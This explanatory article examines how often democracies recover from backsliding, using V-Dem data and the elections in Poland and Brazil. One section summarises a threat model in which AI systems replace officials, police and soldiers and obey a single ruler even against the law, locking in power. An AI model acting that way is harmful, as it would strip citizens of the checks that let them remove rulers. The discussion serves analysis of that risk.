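# Democratic recoveries after backsliding, and whether AI would block them

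## What are democratic backsliding and recovery, and where does AI come in?

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media and other checks on power by an elected government. The process has reversed in several countries. Brazilian voters removed President Jair Bolsonaro in 2022. Polish voters ended eight years of Law and Justice party government in 2023, and Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026 after sixteen years. South Korea's case was much shorter. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law one night in December 2024, and parliament voted the decree down within hours.

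Some writers on artificial intelligence fear that the next such leader could avoid defeat. Each defeat depended on something the incumbent did not fully control, such as an election the opposition could still win, media and parties still able to campaign, or officials and soldiers unwilling to carry out certain orders. An AI-enabled incumbent (a sitting government that uses AI for persuasion, surveillance, administration or force to stay in power) might be able to remove those checks. How plausible that is depends on how backsliding works and which kind of AI the writer has in mind.

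### Backsliding, coups and self-coups

Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) defines democratic backsliding broadly, as any state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain a democracy, which includes military coups. Brazil, Poland and Hungary experienced what she calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected government removes the checks on its own power one at a time, making each change by vote, referendum or lawful decree. Many scholars now use "backsliding" to mean only this kind. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy 2026), for example, defines it as the gradual and piecemeal erosion of democracy under elected governments.

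Türkiye's 2010 constitutional referendum is an example of a single step in backsliding. The governing Justice and Development Party, led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, put twenty-six amendments to voters as one package, which they could only accept or reject whole. Most were reforms that few democrats would oppose, such as collective bargaining for civil servants. But the package also gave the president, as Bermeo recounts, the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court, and it moved decisions about which parties may legally compete from the courts to the legislature. Some supporters of democracy voted for it under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". In 2014, another law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges and control the board that disciplines them. Within six months, more than three thousand judges had lost their posts.

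In 2010 the government amended the constitution legally, with a majority behind it. Backsliding is hard to resist at the time because it can proceed by legal steps like these. Somer and McCoy describe a "regime uncertainty" that divides the opposition. Some people see policies they dislike but which the winners of an election are entitled to pass, while others see a pattern that will end in one-party rule. Both readings fit the early evidence. An opposition that warns of the danger too soon can look self-interested to voters, and one that waits may find that the government now controls the courts it meant to appeal to. But the legal method also leaves the incumbent at risk of being voted out, because a leader who justifies every step by his electoral mandate has to keep holding elections.

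A military coup is quicker and plainly illegal. Soldiers or other members of the state elite try to throw out the sitting executive. In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office tries to take unlawful powers, usually by disabling the legislature or the courts. Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992, when he closed Congress with the army's support. Bermeo counted five self-coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. There have been more recent attempts, including Yoon's martial-law decree and a self-coup in Tunisia that led to one of the steepest one-year falls in democracy anywhere since 2000, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

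A leader needs different kinds of cooperation for the two routes, so a technology would have to help him in different ways. A self-coup requires soldiers and police to obey unlawful orders within a few hours. Backsliding rarely requires anything so drastic on a given day, but voters, legislators, judges and civil servants have to go along with it for years.

### How V-Dem measures the decline

Most figures on backsliding and recovery come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Much of what matters cannot be looked up and has to be judged, such as whether a parliament with the legal right to investigate the government really does so. V-Dem puts such questions to country experts, typically five for each country and year, who choose from a short scale of answers, each described in words.

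Experts do not all use a scale in the same way. One may choose "somewhat" respected where another, with the same facts in mind, chooses "weakly" (V-Dem 2018). A statistical model corrects for this by estimating how strictly each expert applies the scale and how reliable each is relative to the others. The model draws on ratings from experts who cover several countries and on invented test cases that many experts rate. For each question, it produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

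V-Dem then combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. The one most important for tracking decline is the Electoral Democracy Index, whose construction Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, set out in full. It has five components: whether officials are elected, how many adults may vote, how clean elections are, how free people are to form parties and associations, and how free expression and the media are. Half of the index is a weighted average of the five and half is their product:

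Index = ½ × (⅛ officials + ⅛ suffrage + ¼ clean elections + ¼ association + ¼ expression) + ½ × (officials × suffrage × clean elections × association × expression)

The two halves reflect different ideas about democracy. Universal suffrage means little if the count is fraudulent, and multiplication captures this because one very low component pulls the whole product down. But a country that restricts the vote while leaving people free to organise and publish is more democratic than one that also denies those freedoms, and averaging gives it credit for them. Coppedge and colleagues illustrate this by comparing Switzerland before 1971, when women could not vote in national elections, with Italy under Mussolini.

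For example, a hypothetical country that scores 1 on elected officials and suffrage and 0.8 on the other three components has an index of 0.68. If the government then takes over most of the media, and expression drops to 0.5 while the other scores stay the same, the average falls from 0.85 to 0.78 and the product falls from 0.51 to 0.32. The index drops by about 0.13, to 0.55, although the election officials have done nothing different.

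A drop of that size is enough for what V-Dem calls an autocratization episode, a period of substantial and sustained decline. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules. An episode starts when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the index rises by 0.03 in a single year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without another yearly fall of 0.01. Because small declines may take several years to add up, V-Dem sometimes recognises an episode late and backdates its start, so its counts for the most recent years are provisional.

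The rules define an autocratization episode by the size of the fall in the Electoral Democracy Index, regardless of who caused it. A military coup therefore produces an episode, and a decade of court-packing can too. The index has no component for the courts. V-Dem covers judges and parliamentary oversight in a second measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, but uses the electoral index to date episodes. A government could take control of a constitutional court, as in the Turkish example, and no episode would begin until the effects reached elections, associations or the media.

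V-Dem also sorts countries into types. In an electoral democracy, multiparty elections are free and fair, and people have enough freedom of expression and association to make them meaningful. Researchers commonly treat a score of about 0.5 as the minimum. An electoral autocracy also holds multiparty elections, but they are too unfair to count as democratic. Democratic breakdown happens when a country goes from being an electoral democracy to being an electoral autocracy or something worse. Nord and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, twenty-one countries were so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side.

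The opposition can sometimes still win after a democracy breaks down. V-Dem classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy in its data for 2025, months before Hungarian voters removed the government. Poland and Brazil avoided breakdown altogether, according to a V-Dem policy brief of January 2025. The category of electoral autocracy covers both regimes that voters can still end and regimes that they cannot, though the practical difference is large.

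### Removal and rebuilding

Recovery has two stages, and a country can complete the first but get stuck in the second. In the first, removal, an incumbent who has been eroding democracy loses office or an attempted power grab fails. In the second, rebuilding, the courts, media, prosecutors and electoral rules regain their independence.

The reason is that changes made by law stay in force until somebody lawfully undoes them. Judges appointed by the old government keep their seats, and a president or court loyal to it may be able to block new legislation. Authoritarian holdovers are the laws, appointees and veto powers that outlast the incumbent who put them there. A self-coup that fails within hours leaves far fewer of them than a decade of legislation does.

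Research has tended to concentrate on the first stage. Nord and colleagues observed in their 2024 paper that studies of resistance usually end when the decline stops. To follow countries further, they proposed a concept that V-Dem now calls the U-turn, in which an autocratization episode is followed within five years by renewed democratization linked to it. A U-turn need not restore everything a country lost. Argentina fell from 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index in 1930 to 0.11 the next year, after a coup. By 1933 it had climbed back only to 0.28, recovering less than half of the loss.

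Somer and McCoy apply a stricter standard. They count a country as recovered only if it returns to its original quality of democracy, and they call the recovery sustained only if the country then holds that level for five years. They class Bolivia, Moldova and Serbia among the "arrested reversals", countries where democracy began to recover and then started to erode again. Czechia regained its earlier level after 2021, but its 2025 election returned to power Andrej Babiš, whom they count as a previous backslider. Published recovery rates differ widely, partly because researchers disagree about how much of its earlier democratic quality a country must regain to count as recovered.

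AI could matter at either stage, but its effect on each needs separate evidence. It might help an incumbent stay in office, or help the people he leaves behind in state institutions obstruct his successors.

### Two kinds of AI

Arguments that AI would block democratic recoveries often conflate two technologies that would work quite differently. Governments and parties already have the first kind: generated video, chatbots, facial recognition, and software that searches large bodies of data. A governing party can use these to produce attack advertisements cheaply, answer voters individually, pick out faces in a crowd of protesters, or find critics with irregular tax returns. But people still have to order and make an arrest, and in most systems a judge has to approve it afterwards. These tools let cooperative staff do more without giving uncooperative officials any new reason to obey.

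The second kind consists of systems that can themselves do the work of officials, police or soldiers. The best-known treatment is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse, leak or strike. If AI systems and robots could do these jobs and obeyed one person, refusal would do the ruler little harm, and a general strike would lose most of its force. Forethought applies the same reasoning to backsliding. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce the tax code or the building regulations in full against his opponents alone. Loyal systems could also replace people in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

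This would be a new situation, and if it lasted it would amount to lock-in, where ordinary political means can no longer reverse a ruler's hold on power. It would happen only if AI systems were good enough to replace people in these roles, the government put them there, and they followed the leader even when his orders conflicted with the law. Forethought expects public pressure against such obedience, though it thinks military competition or a crisis could override that pressure. In April 2025, it judged the necessary capabilities to be far beyond those of existing systems.

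One of its scenarios shows how easily the two kinds merge. A head of state with sole access to a huge AI workforce wins landslides through targeted messages, watches the population, sues his opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack as a pretext for emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. Present AI tools are somewhat relevant to the first few steps but almost irrelevant to the last, which still requires armed people to side with the president against the legislature. A study showing that chatbots can change minds would not be evidence about that last step.

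The boundary between the two kinds is moving, and it will probably reach office work well before policing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's tests can't reliably measure beyond that length. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its own system could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). Such agents could plausibly take over part of the paperwork of a tax office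 or a censor, but none of these results concerns an agent that can disperse a crowd or hold a parliament building.

A change of this kind would not require a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that power could also concentrate gradually, which sounds closer to backsliding than to martial law. One of the remedies she favoured was giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, since a court or a parliament can use them as well as a president can.

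Judging whether AI would block democratic recovery therefore requires asking three questions about each condition for recovery. Has AI removed this condition anywhere? Could governments remove it with the AI tools they have now? Would AI systems capable of replacing officials, police and soldiers change the answer?

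## How often do countries recover, and do the recoveries last?

Estimates of how often countries recover, and whether the recoveries last, vary widely. By one count, nearly three-quarters of recent declines have turned around. By another, only four of twenty-five eroding democracies have regained their former quality. By a third, about nine in ten returns to democracy were followed by another decline within five years. All three figures are based on V-Dem's scores, and they differ mainly because the researchers started with different sets of countries and defined recovery differently.

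### Three counts of recovery

In the version of V-Dem's U-turns study published in 2025, Nord and colleagues found that 52% of all autocratization episodes between 1900 and 2023 became U-turns, as did 73% of those in the last thirty years. Marina Nord, the lead author, gave the totals in a presentation as 102 U-turns among 198 episodes. In nine out of ten U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier democracy score.

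These numbers cover every substantial decline, including declines in countries that were already autocracies, so a harsh regime that becomes harsher and then eases off can count as a U-turn. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined an earlier edition of the data and found that, of the 68 turnarounds that brought a country back to roughly its old level, 36 began and ended in countries that were not democracies. Some U-turns show even less recovery. President Kais Saied of Tunisia carried out a self-coup in 2021 and then held elections that most parties boycotted. The return of elections raised Tunisia's score enough to register as a U-turn, though Nord and colleagues call it only a "technical" one in their 2026 report.

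Bianchi and colleagues studied whether recoveries last, looking only at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. They counted a recovery as enduring if the country's score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell by no more than 0.05 over the following five years. They report that 81.8% of recoveries before 1994 endured, compared with only 10.5% of those since.

The recent figure of 10.5% is based on very few cases, and it isn't clear how many. It equals two out of 19, but the accepted manuscript lists 21 recoveries since 1994, of which two endured, and that would be 9.5%. The earlier figure of 81.8% doesn't match the manuscript either, because no whole number out of the 19 recoveries listed before 1994 gives that percentage. Five of the 21 recent recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to know whether they would last. Without those five,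 the result is two out of 16, or 12.5%. The broad finding holds under any of these corrections, and in the abstract of the published article Bianchi and colleagues write only that "almost all" of the countries failed to sustain their recoveries.

The timing of the data is a bigger problem, because a count that stops in 2022 will overstate how often recoveries fail unless researchers exclude every recovery completed after 2017. A recovery completed in 2019, for example, could have failed by 2022 but could not yet have lasted five years.

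The five-year standard is also an unreliable guide to how a country is doing. A democracy whose score slips from 0.70 to 0.64 fails the standard but is still a democracy. The two countries that met it, Malawi and Mali, had both stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

Somer and McCoy's count is the narrowest, because it covers only slow erosion. A country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index must fall continuously for at least five years, by at least 0.1 in total and by no more than 0.084 in any one year, which is the average fall after a coup. Twenty-five countries have met these conditions since 1990. By 2024, when the ratings end, four of them had regained their original score, nine were still eroding, six had begun to recover and then started eroding again, and another six had only recently begun to recover. Of the four full recoveries, only Sri Lanka's had lasted five years. Somer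 and McCoy published these results on 8 April 2026, just before Hungary voted.

| Source | Cases | Period | Standard for recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues | All autocratization episodes, including those in autocracies | 1900–2023 | Substantial democratization within five years of the decline | 102 of 198 (52%); 73% in the last thirty years |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Returns to democracy after a spell of autocracy | 1994–2022 | Score falls by no more than 0.05 in the next five years | 2 of 16 to 21 |
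| Somer and McCoy | Countries with slow erosion under elected governments | 1990–2024 | Full return to the original score | 4 of 25 |

Even if 90% of U-turns restore a country's score, about 90% of recent returns to democracy can still fade, because a country that recovers fully and then declines again counts in both figures.

Whether Sri Lanka's recovery counts as lasting depends on when the assessment ends. President Mahinda Rajapaksa, who had weakened the courts and repressed journalists, lost the 2015 election to Maithripala Sirisena. Three years later, Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and gave the job to Rajapaksa. That move failed, but Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency in 2019. Bianchi and colleagues cite this history as an example of a recovery that didn't last. Then mass protests drove Gotabaya from office in 2022, voters chose a president from outside the traditional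 parties in 2024, and by 2025 Sri Lanka had the highest democracy score in its history. Somer and McCoy classify Sri Lanka as the one sustained success.

Whether a country counts as recovered can also depend on the edition of the data. Somer and McCoy, using V-Dem's 2025 dataset, list Poland as fully recovered, while Nord and colleagues, using the 2026 edition, find it still below its 2015 level.

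### The odds for a democracy that has begun to erode

None of these three counts directly gives the odds that a democracy will recover once it starts to erode. Estimating those odds requires counting all democracies that start to erode, whether or not they later become autocracies or recover.

V-Dem's policy brief of January 2025 comes closest to measuring how often countries recover. V-Dem found 64 autocratization episodes that began in democracies between 1994 and 2023, in 54 countries. Of the 49 whose outcome was known, 41 (84%) ended in democratic breakdown. But democracy returned through a U-turn in 54% of the breakdown cases, which V-Dem equates to 42% of all the episodes that began in democracies. Including the eight cases that avoided breakdown, the country either stayed a democracy or became one again fairly soon in a little under three in five episodes.

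The breakdown rate is uncertain because fifteen episodes are unfinished. It would fall to 64% if all of those countries remained democracies and rise to 88% if they all broke down. The unfinished episodes may well end in breakdown less often than the finished ones did, because a breakdown ends an episode at once, while an episode in a surviving democracy can stay unfinished for years.

These are also averages over very different countries and kinds of decline. V-Dem's episodes include coups, which Somer and McCoy leave out. *Why Democracies Survive*, a more optimistic essay published in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2022, covers 1920 to 2019 and concludes that democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. It attributes much of this to economic development, which sustains multiparty politics, and to competition between parties, which even determined demagogues have struggled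 to stop. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with an 84% breakdown rate unless the two studies count different events as backsliding. V-Dem's 0.10 threshold, for example, excludes milder cases. A rich democracy in its first year of erosion probably has better odds than V-Dem's average, but these figures don't show how much better.

Bianchi and colleagues' findings bear on whether countries keep democracy after regaining it, but they cover only countries that had first become autocracies. They discuss Brazil and Poland at length, but V-Dem classes both as democracies that eroded without breaking down, so the 90% failure rate is not an estimate of either country's chances. For slow erosion in general, Somer and McCoy's four out of 25 is an interim count rather than a probability, because 15 of their countries were still eroding or had only just turned around.

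Since 1994, people have had a somewhat better than even chance of living in a democracy again within several years after backsliding. The chance that their country regains everything it lost and keeps it for five years looks much smaller.

### Does recovery have a deadline?

V-Dem also found that successful recoveries tended to come early. On average, the decline stopped within four years of starting and had reversed within six, about the length of one electoral cycle. V-Dem concludes that opponents need to act in the early stages.

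That advice may be right, but the average alone can't establish it, because it includes only countries that recovered. Incumbents who are unpopular or make serious mistakes are likely to lose early whatever the opposition does, while strong ones survive to their second and third elections. A fast recovery may therefore reflect a weak incumbent rather than early action by the opposition. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare oppositions that acted early with ones that acted late against equally strong incumbents. Countries can also recover after more than one electoral cycle. Poland's Law and Justice party governed for eight years before it lost.

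V-Dem wrote in the brief that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had broken down and then returned to its previous level if the decline had lasted more than ten years. It described reversing a decline after a decade as "close to impossible".

Hungary is the obvious challenge to this. Its democracy began to decline when Orbán took office in 2010, and V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. By 2025, its score on the Liberal Democracy Index had fallen by 0.451, more than that of any other country then autocratizing. Voters removed the government in April 2026, in its sixteenth year.

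V-Dem's claim was about returning to the previous level of democracy, so the election does not refute it. Hungary has completed only the removal stage. Poland gained 0.228 on the same index between 2022 and 2025 and was still short of its old score. Hungary would need to gain almost twice as much to return to its own. V-Dem's first ratings to cover any of the period after the election are due in 2027, and a full recovery, if it happens, will probably take several more years to show.

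But the result counts against the broader idea that voters can't remove an incumbent after ten years of democratic erosion. Anyone who read "close to impossible" as a forecast that Orbán could not lose would have been wrong.

There were already reasons to doubt a general ten-year limit. The Gambia had been one of Africa's longest-standing democracies when soldiers seized power in 1994. An opposition candidate won the presidency in 2016, and the country has since gained 0.412 on the Liberal Democracy Index. V-Dem's definition of a U-turn excludes late recoveries, so it does not list this one, which began long after the five-year limit. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (Chong and Gradstein, 2026) compares how long democracies and autocracies last, using V-Dem's data from 1900 to 2024. Autocracies appear more durable, but most of that advantage disappears when the paper accounts for historical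 composition.

The ten-year finding may still hold for slow declines in democracies, where an incumbent has had time to replace judges and buy up newspapers. Few such declines are old enough to test it, because executive aggrandizement became the usual form of backsliding only in recent decades. With so few cases, each new one can noticeably change the record.

### The world in 2025, and the United States

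At the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries autocratizing and 18 democratizing. Twenty years earlier, 12 were autocratizing and 27 democratizing. The number autocratizing has fallen from a peak of 50 in 2021, but countries also leave that list once their governments have established stable autocracies, as happened in Russia and Türkiye.

Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have already broken down. Ten of the 18 democratizing countries are making U-turns. Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland reversed their decline before their democracies broke down. Mauritius fell just below the threshold for democracy in 2023, elected a new government in 2024, and was a democracy again in 2025. Not all ten U-turn countries are recovered democracies. Zambia is still on the list even though its new government has eroded rights so much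 that V-Dem again classifies the country as an autocracy.

In January 2025, V-Dem named the United States as a recent example of a democracy that had eroded without breaking down. A year later, V-Dem again listed it as autocratizing. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.218 between 2023 and 2025. V-Dem had classed it as a liberal democracy for more than fifty years, but now classes it only as an electoral democracy. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger fall in a single year, five of them after military coups.

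The decline in the United States is uneven. V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century. Freedom of expression and the media fell to their lowest level in sixty years. The ratings for elections hardly moved. Because the Electoral Democracy Index has no component for Congress or the courts, most of the fall that put the country on the list must have come from the ratings for expression.

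As of early October 2026, the United States has yet to hold a nationwide election under this administration. The congressional midterms on 3 November will be the first such test of the country's electoral ratings. An opposition victory would not remove the president, but an opposition-controlled Congress could restore some of the oversight whose loss lowered the score. Whether officials run the vote and the count normally, and whether losing candidates accept the results, will matter as much to V-Dem's ratings as who wins.

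### Could the ratings exaggerate the decline?

Political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng question whether the worldwide decline is real. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they looked at indicators that depend less on expert judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of global backsliding over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because the media and other scholars were discussing backsliding so much. If so, a country could score lower than it would have ten years earlier for the same conduct.

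Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, most of them from V-Dem, replied the same year. They argued that the supposedly objective indicators also require judgement and miss much of what backsliding involves, and that the evidence did not support the explanation that experts had grown more pessimistic. V-Dem's invented test cases can show that one expert is stricter than another, but they help less if all the experts become stricter about real countries at the same time.

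The dispute affects recovery rates as well as the number of countries counted as eroding. If ratings have generally become harsher, some recorded declines never happened, and recoveries look shorter than they were. Bianchi and colleagues' standard is especially sensitive to this, because a downward drift of only 0.05 over five years is enough to make a lasting recovery count as a failed one. The larger declines are less doubtful, since pessimism among raters could not plausibly account for a fall as large as Hungary's 0.45. The changes to Hungary's courts, electoral law and media ownership are also on the public record.

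Counting defeated incumbents is also an imperfect measure, because it shows whether voters can still remove a government but not how hard the government has made it for them. Hungary's 2026 election would count in democracy's favour, even though the opposition had to win it in a country that V-Dem had classed as an autocracy for eight years.

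## How were incumbents voted out in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023?

Voters in Brazil and Poland removed their governments within a year of each other, but the transfers of power went differently. Law and Justice (PiS), which had governed Poland since 2015, lost its majority in October 2023 and left office after failing to find coalition partners. Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022 by 1.8 percentage points. He and the heads of the armed forces then discussed emergency measures that might have kept him in power, but the commanders of the army and air force refused to take part.

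### What PiS controlled, and what it didn't

By 2023, PiS had put loyalists on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, and had gained power over the council that nominates judges. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, used V-Dem's ratings to compare judicial independence in 22 countries that had backslid. Poland's rating fell from 3.65 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 4, the largest drop of any country in the comparison, including Hungary.

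The party also controlled TVP, the public broadcaster. The most detailed account of the campaign is ODIHR's *Republic of Poland Parliamentary Elections 15 October 2023* (2024), the final report of election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The observers monitored the evening news on TVP's main channel and found that the government and PiS received 37% of the political coverage, almost all of it positive. Civic Coalition (KO), the main opposition group, led by former prime minister Donald Tusk, received 43%, and about four-fifths of that was negative. Regulators had also allowed only TVP to keep broadcasting in an older format, which left about 900,000 households with no direct access to any other broadcaster.

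State companies helped PiS reach voters. In 2021, the state fuel company Orlen bought Polska Press, which publishes 20 of Poland's 24 regional daily newspapers, and a shake-up of senior newsroom staff followed. During the campaign, two Polska Press papers refused advertisements from opposition parties. PiS also held a referendum on election day, with questions on migration, the Belarus border fence, the retirement age and the sale of state assets that echoed its campaign. Polish law limits what parties may spend on an election but not what may be spent on a referendum. Twelve foundations tied to state companies registered to campaign in the referendum, and they could pay for messages that helped PiS without counting towards the party's limit.

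But PiS did not control the main private broadcasters. In 2021, the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed a PiS bill whose stated aim was to limit foreign ownership of the media. Critics saw it as an attempt to force the American owner of TVN, a network critical of the government, to sell. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, vetoed the bill that December. If he had signed it, the opposition might have entered the campaign without its most sympathetic national channel.

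PiS had some grounds for saying that the private media leaned against it. TVN gave the government and PiS 43% of its political coverage, most of it negative. But Polsat, the other big private network, was mostly neutral, and only TVP was both legally required to be impartial and funded largely by the state.

PiS would also have struggled to falsify the count. *Democratic Recovery After Significant Backsliding* (Carothers and Carrier, 2025) describes the National Electoral Commission as loyal to PiS, but the party had nominated only three of the commission's nine members. Other parliamentary groups had nominated four, and two senior courts had each sent a judge. There was more reason to worry about the polling stations. Thirty-one committees that ran no candidates had placed 38,459 people among the poll workers, and many of ODIHR's interviewees suspected these committees were working for PiS.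 But officials published the results for each polling station, and a civil society group made its own tally. Anyone who changed the national total would have had to contradict figures that local poll workers had already signed.

The opposition controlled some local governments. The mayor of Warsaw was a deputy leader of the largest opposition party, and the city's publicity sometimes helped KO. PiS was therefore not the only party to misuse public resources, but it controlled far more of them.

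In 2023, Poland's PiS government set up a commission to investigate Russian influence. Critics nicknamed the law behind it "Lex Tusk" because the commission could have disqualified candidates. The European Commission opened legal proceedings, and parliament removed the power to disqualify candidates before the election. If PiS legislators had kept that power and the commission had used it against Tusk, the opposition would have lost its best-known leader in the middle of a campaign.

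ODIHR concluded that the election was competitive and offered voters a wide choice, but that PiS had a clear advantage through its influence over state resources and public media. Polish citizen observers, whose findings EPDE (2024) published, saw no incidents during voting serious enough to affect the result, but they thought the abuse of public resources might have made the campaign unequal. The opposition therefore had to overcome an unfair campaign, but it could expect officials to count its votes honestly.

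### Three lists and one promise

The opposition ran three separate lists for the Sejm: KO, the centrist Third Way and the New Left. They promised before the election to govern together if they won enough seats. For the Senate, where the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, they agreed on a single slate to avoid splitting their vote.

Running separately for the Sejm was risky. The chamber's 460 seats go to lists in rough proportion to their votes, but a party needs at least 5% of the national vote to win any, and a coalition such as Third Way needs 8%. Separate lists also gave voters who disliked both PiS and Tusk another option. Carothers and Carrier note that leaders of Tusk's party urged people to support its allies too, which appealed to former PiS voters and people tired of the contest between the two big parties.

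| List | Share of vote | Seats in the Sejm |
|---|---|---|
| PiS | 35.4% | 194 |
| Civic Coalition (KO) | 30.7% | 157 |
| Third Way | 14.4% | 65 |
| New Left | 8.6% | 26 |
| Confederation | 7.2% | 18 |

The three opposition lists won 248 seats, 17 more than they needed for a majority. The same level of discontent could have produced a different result if opposition leaders and voters had made slightly different choices. If Third Way had fallen below 8%, it would have won no seats in the Sejm. The other two opposition lists, KO and the New Left, together won 39.3% of the vote, less than the 42.6% for PiS and Confederation, a far-right party that had made no pact with the opposition.

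Turnout in Poland was a record 74.38%. PiS had worked to raise it in the countryside, where the party was strongest. A law passed in March 2023 led to 3,872 new polling stations, nearly all of them rural, and free transport for voters in places without buses. The government also offered money for fire stations to the small municipalities with the highest turnout. But turnout rose among the government's opponents too. Carothers and Carrier attribute much of the opposition's energy to young people angry about abortion restrictions, the courts, and the government's treatment of women and gay people.

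### The handover in Warsaw

Kaczyński, the PiS leader, and Tusk both claimed victory on election night. Because PiS had finished first, Duda gave its prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, the first chance to form a government when the new parliament met on 13 November. Morawiecki was 37 votes short of a majority and Confederation could supply only 18, so he had to win over part of the opposition.

Third Way's 65 deputies could have kept PiS in power. Third Way's leaders, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz and Szymon Hołownia, were more conservative than many of Tusk's supporters, and Morawiecki appealed to opposition groups to join him. The two men turned him down and signed a coalition agreement with Tusk. The Sejm rejected Morawiecki's cabinet on 11 December, and Tusk's government took office two days later, 59 days after the election.

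PiS critics had also worried about the Supreme Court chamber that rules on election complaints and validates the results. PiS had created the chamber, and the European Court of Human Rights had found that it was not a tribunal established by law. After the vote, the court received 1,175 complaints, many asking it to annul the results, but the results stood. No party publicly questioned them, so the judges never had to choose between PiS and the official count.

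The delay gave PiS two more months in government, but Duda acted within his constitutional powers, and the new majority could wait him out. Refusing to appoint Tusk after the Sejm had chosen him would have been much more serious.

### Brazil's fight over the voting machines

Bolsonaro controlled much less of the state than PiS did. The party he ran with in 2018 won only about 10% of the seats in the lower house, and judicial independence slipped only from 3.30 to 2.98 during his term, by Kaufman's figures. Carothers and Carrier observe that he constantly attacked judges and journalists but failed to turn those attacks into lasting institutional changes. But he gave many government jobs to military officers, and in 2021 his efforts to control the armed forces led the heads of the army, navy and air force to leave their posts.

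Bolsonaro could not take over the institutions that ran the election, so he tried to discredit it. Brazilians vote on electronic machines, and he claimed that fraudsters had compromised earlier elections. Before the 2022 vote, he warned that Brazil might not have an election at all. The military helped inspect the system and found no fraud. The air force commander later told police that Bolsonaro had received this finding for both rounds of voting, according to Preto no Branco. Yet the defence minister stated that the military's work could neither confirm nor rule out a fair vote, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Ex-comandantes reforçam suspeitas e implicam Bolsonaro em investigação de trama golpista*. His statement allowed the president's supporters to keep believing in fraud.

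Brazil's Superior Electoral Court runs national elections and judges disputes about them. Its president in 2022 was Alexandre de Moraes, who also sat on the Supreme Court and led its investigations into disinformation. Ten days before the runoff, the electoral court authorized him to order social media companies to take down, within two hours, any post repeating a claim the court had already ruled false. He did not have to wait for a new complaint.

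Defenders of this power could argue that ordinary lawsuits move too slowly to stop a false story in the last days of a campaign. V-Dem's 2025 brief, which draws lessons from the Brazilian election, treats an independent electoral authority and active fact-checkers as key to fighting disinformation. The objection is that one judge could decide what voters were allowed to read just before they voted. Bolsonaro's allies consider Moraes's wider crackdown on disinformation heavy-handed, according to WBHM's *Brazil's Supreme Court votes to convict ex-President Bolsonaro of a coup plot*.

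Some of the concern about the Supreme Court comes from scholars who see the danger Bolsonaro posed. Godoy and Perovano (2026), in *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026*, accept that the court was responding to a real anti-democratic movement. But they warn that it stretched the usual limits on judges by opening investigations without a request from prosecutors, and that its new powers may outlast the emergency.

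It is hard to know whether the takedowns changed any votes. The election was close enough that a small effect could have mattered, but neither side has shown that there was one. The dispute over online speech is also separate from Bolsonaro's claim about the voting machines, because a judge who removes posts too freely may treat one campaign unfairly but does not change how votes are counted.

### A narrow win, quickly recognised

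Bolsonaro's opponent, the left-wing former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, chose as his running mate Geraldo Alckmin, a centre-right politician he had once defeated for the presidency. Lula built an alliance that stretched from the far left to the centre-right. Carothers and Carrier argue that this breadth helped him, while Bolsonaro gained little support beyond his core voters. Lula won the runoff on 30 October with 50.9% of the vote to 49.1%, a lead of about 2.1 million votes. Bolsonaro would have won if just over one million Lula voters had chosen him instead, so Lula's choice of Alckmin may well have decided the election.

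On the day of the runoff, federal highway police stopped buses carrying voters, many of them in the northeast, where Lula was strongest. Moraes summoned the force's director, Silvinei Vasques, and the operations ended. The Supreme Court later convicted Vasques as part of the coup plot, as reported in Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025). A longer operation would have been a serious threat in such a close race.

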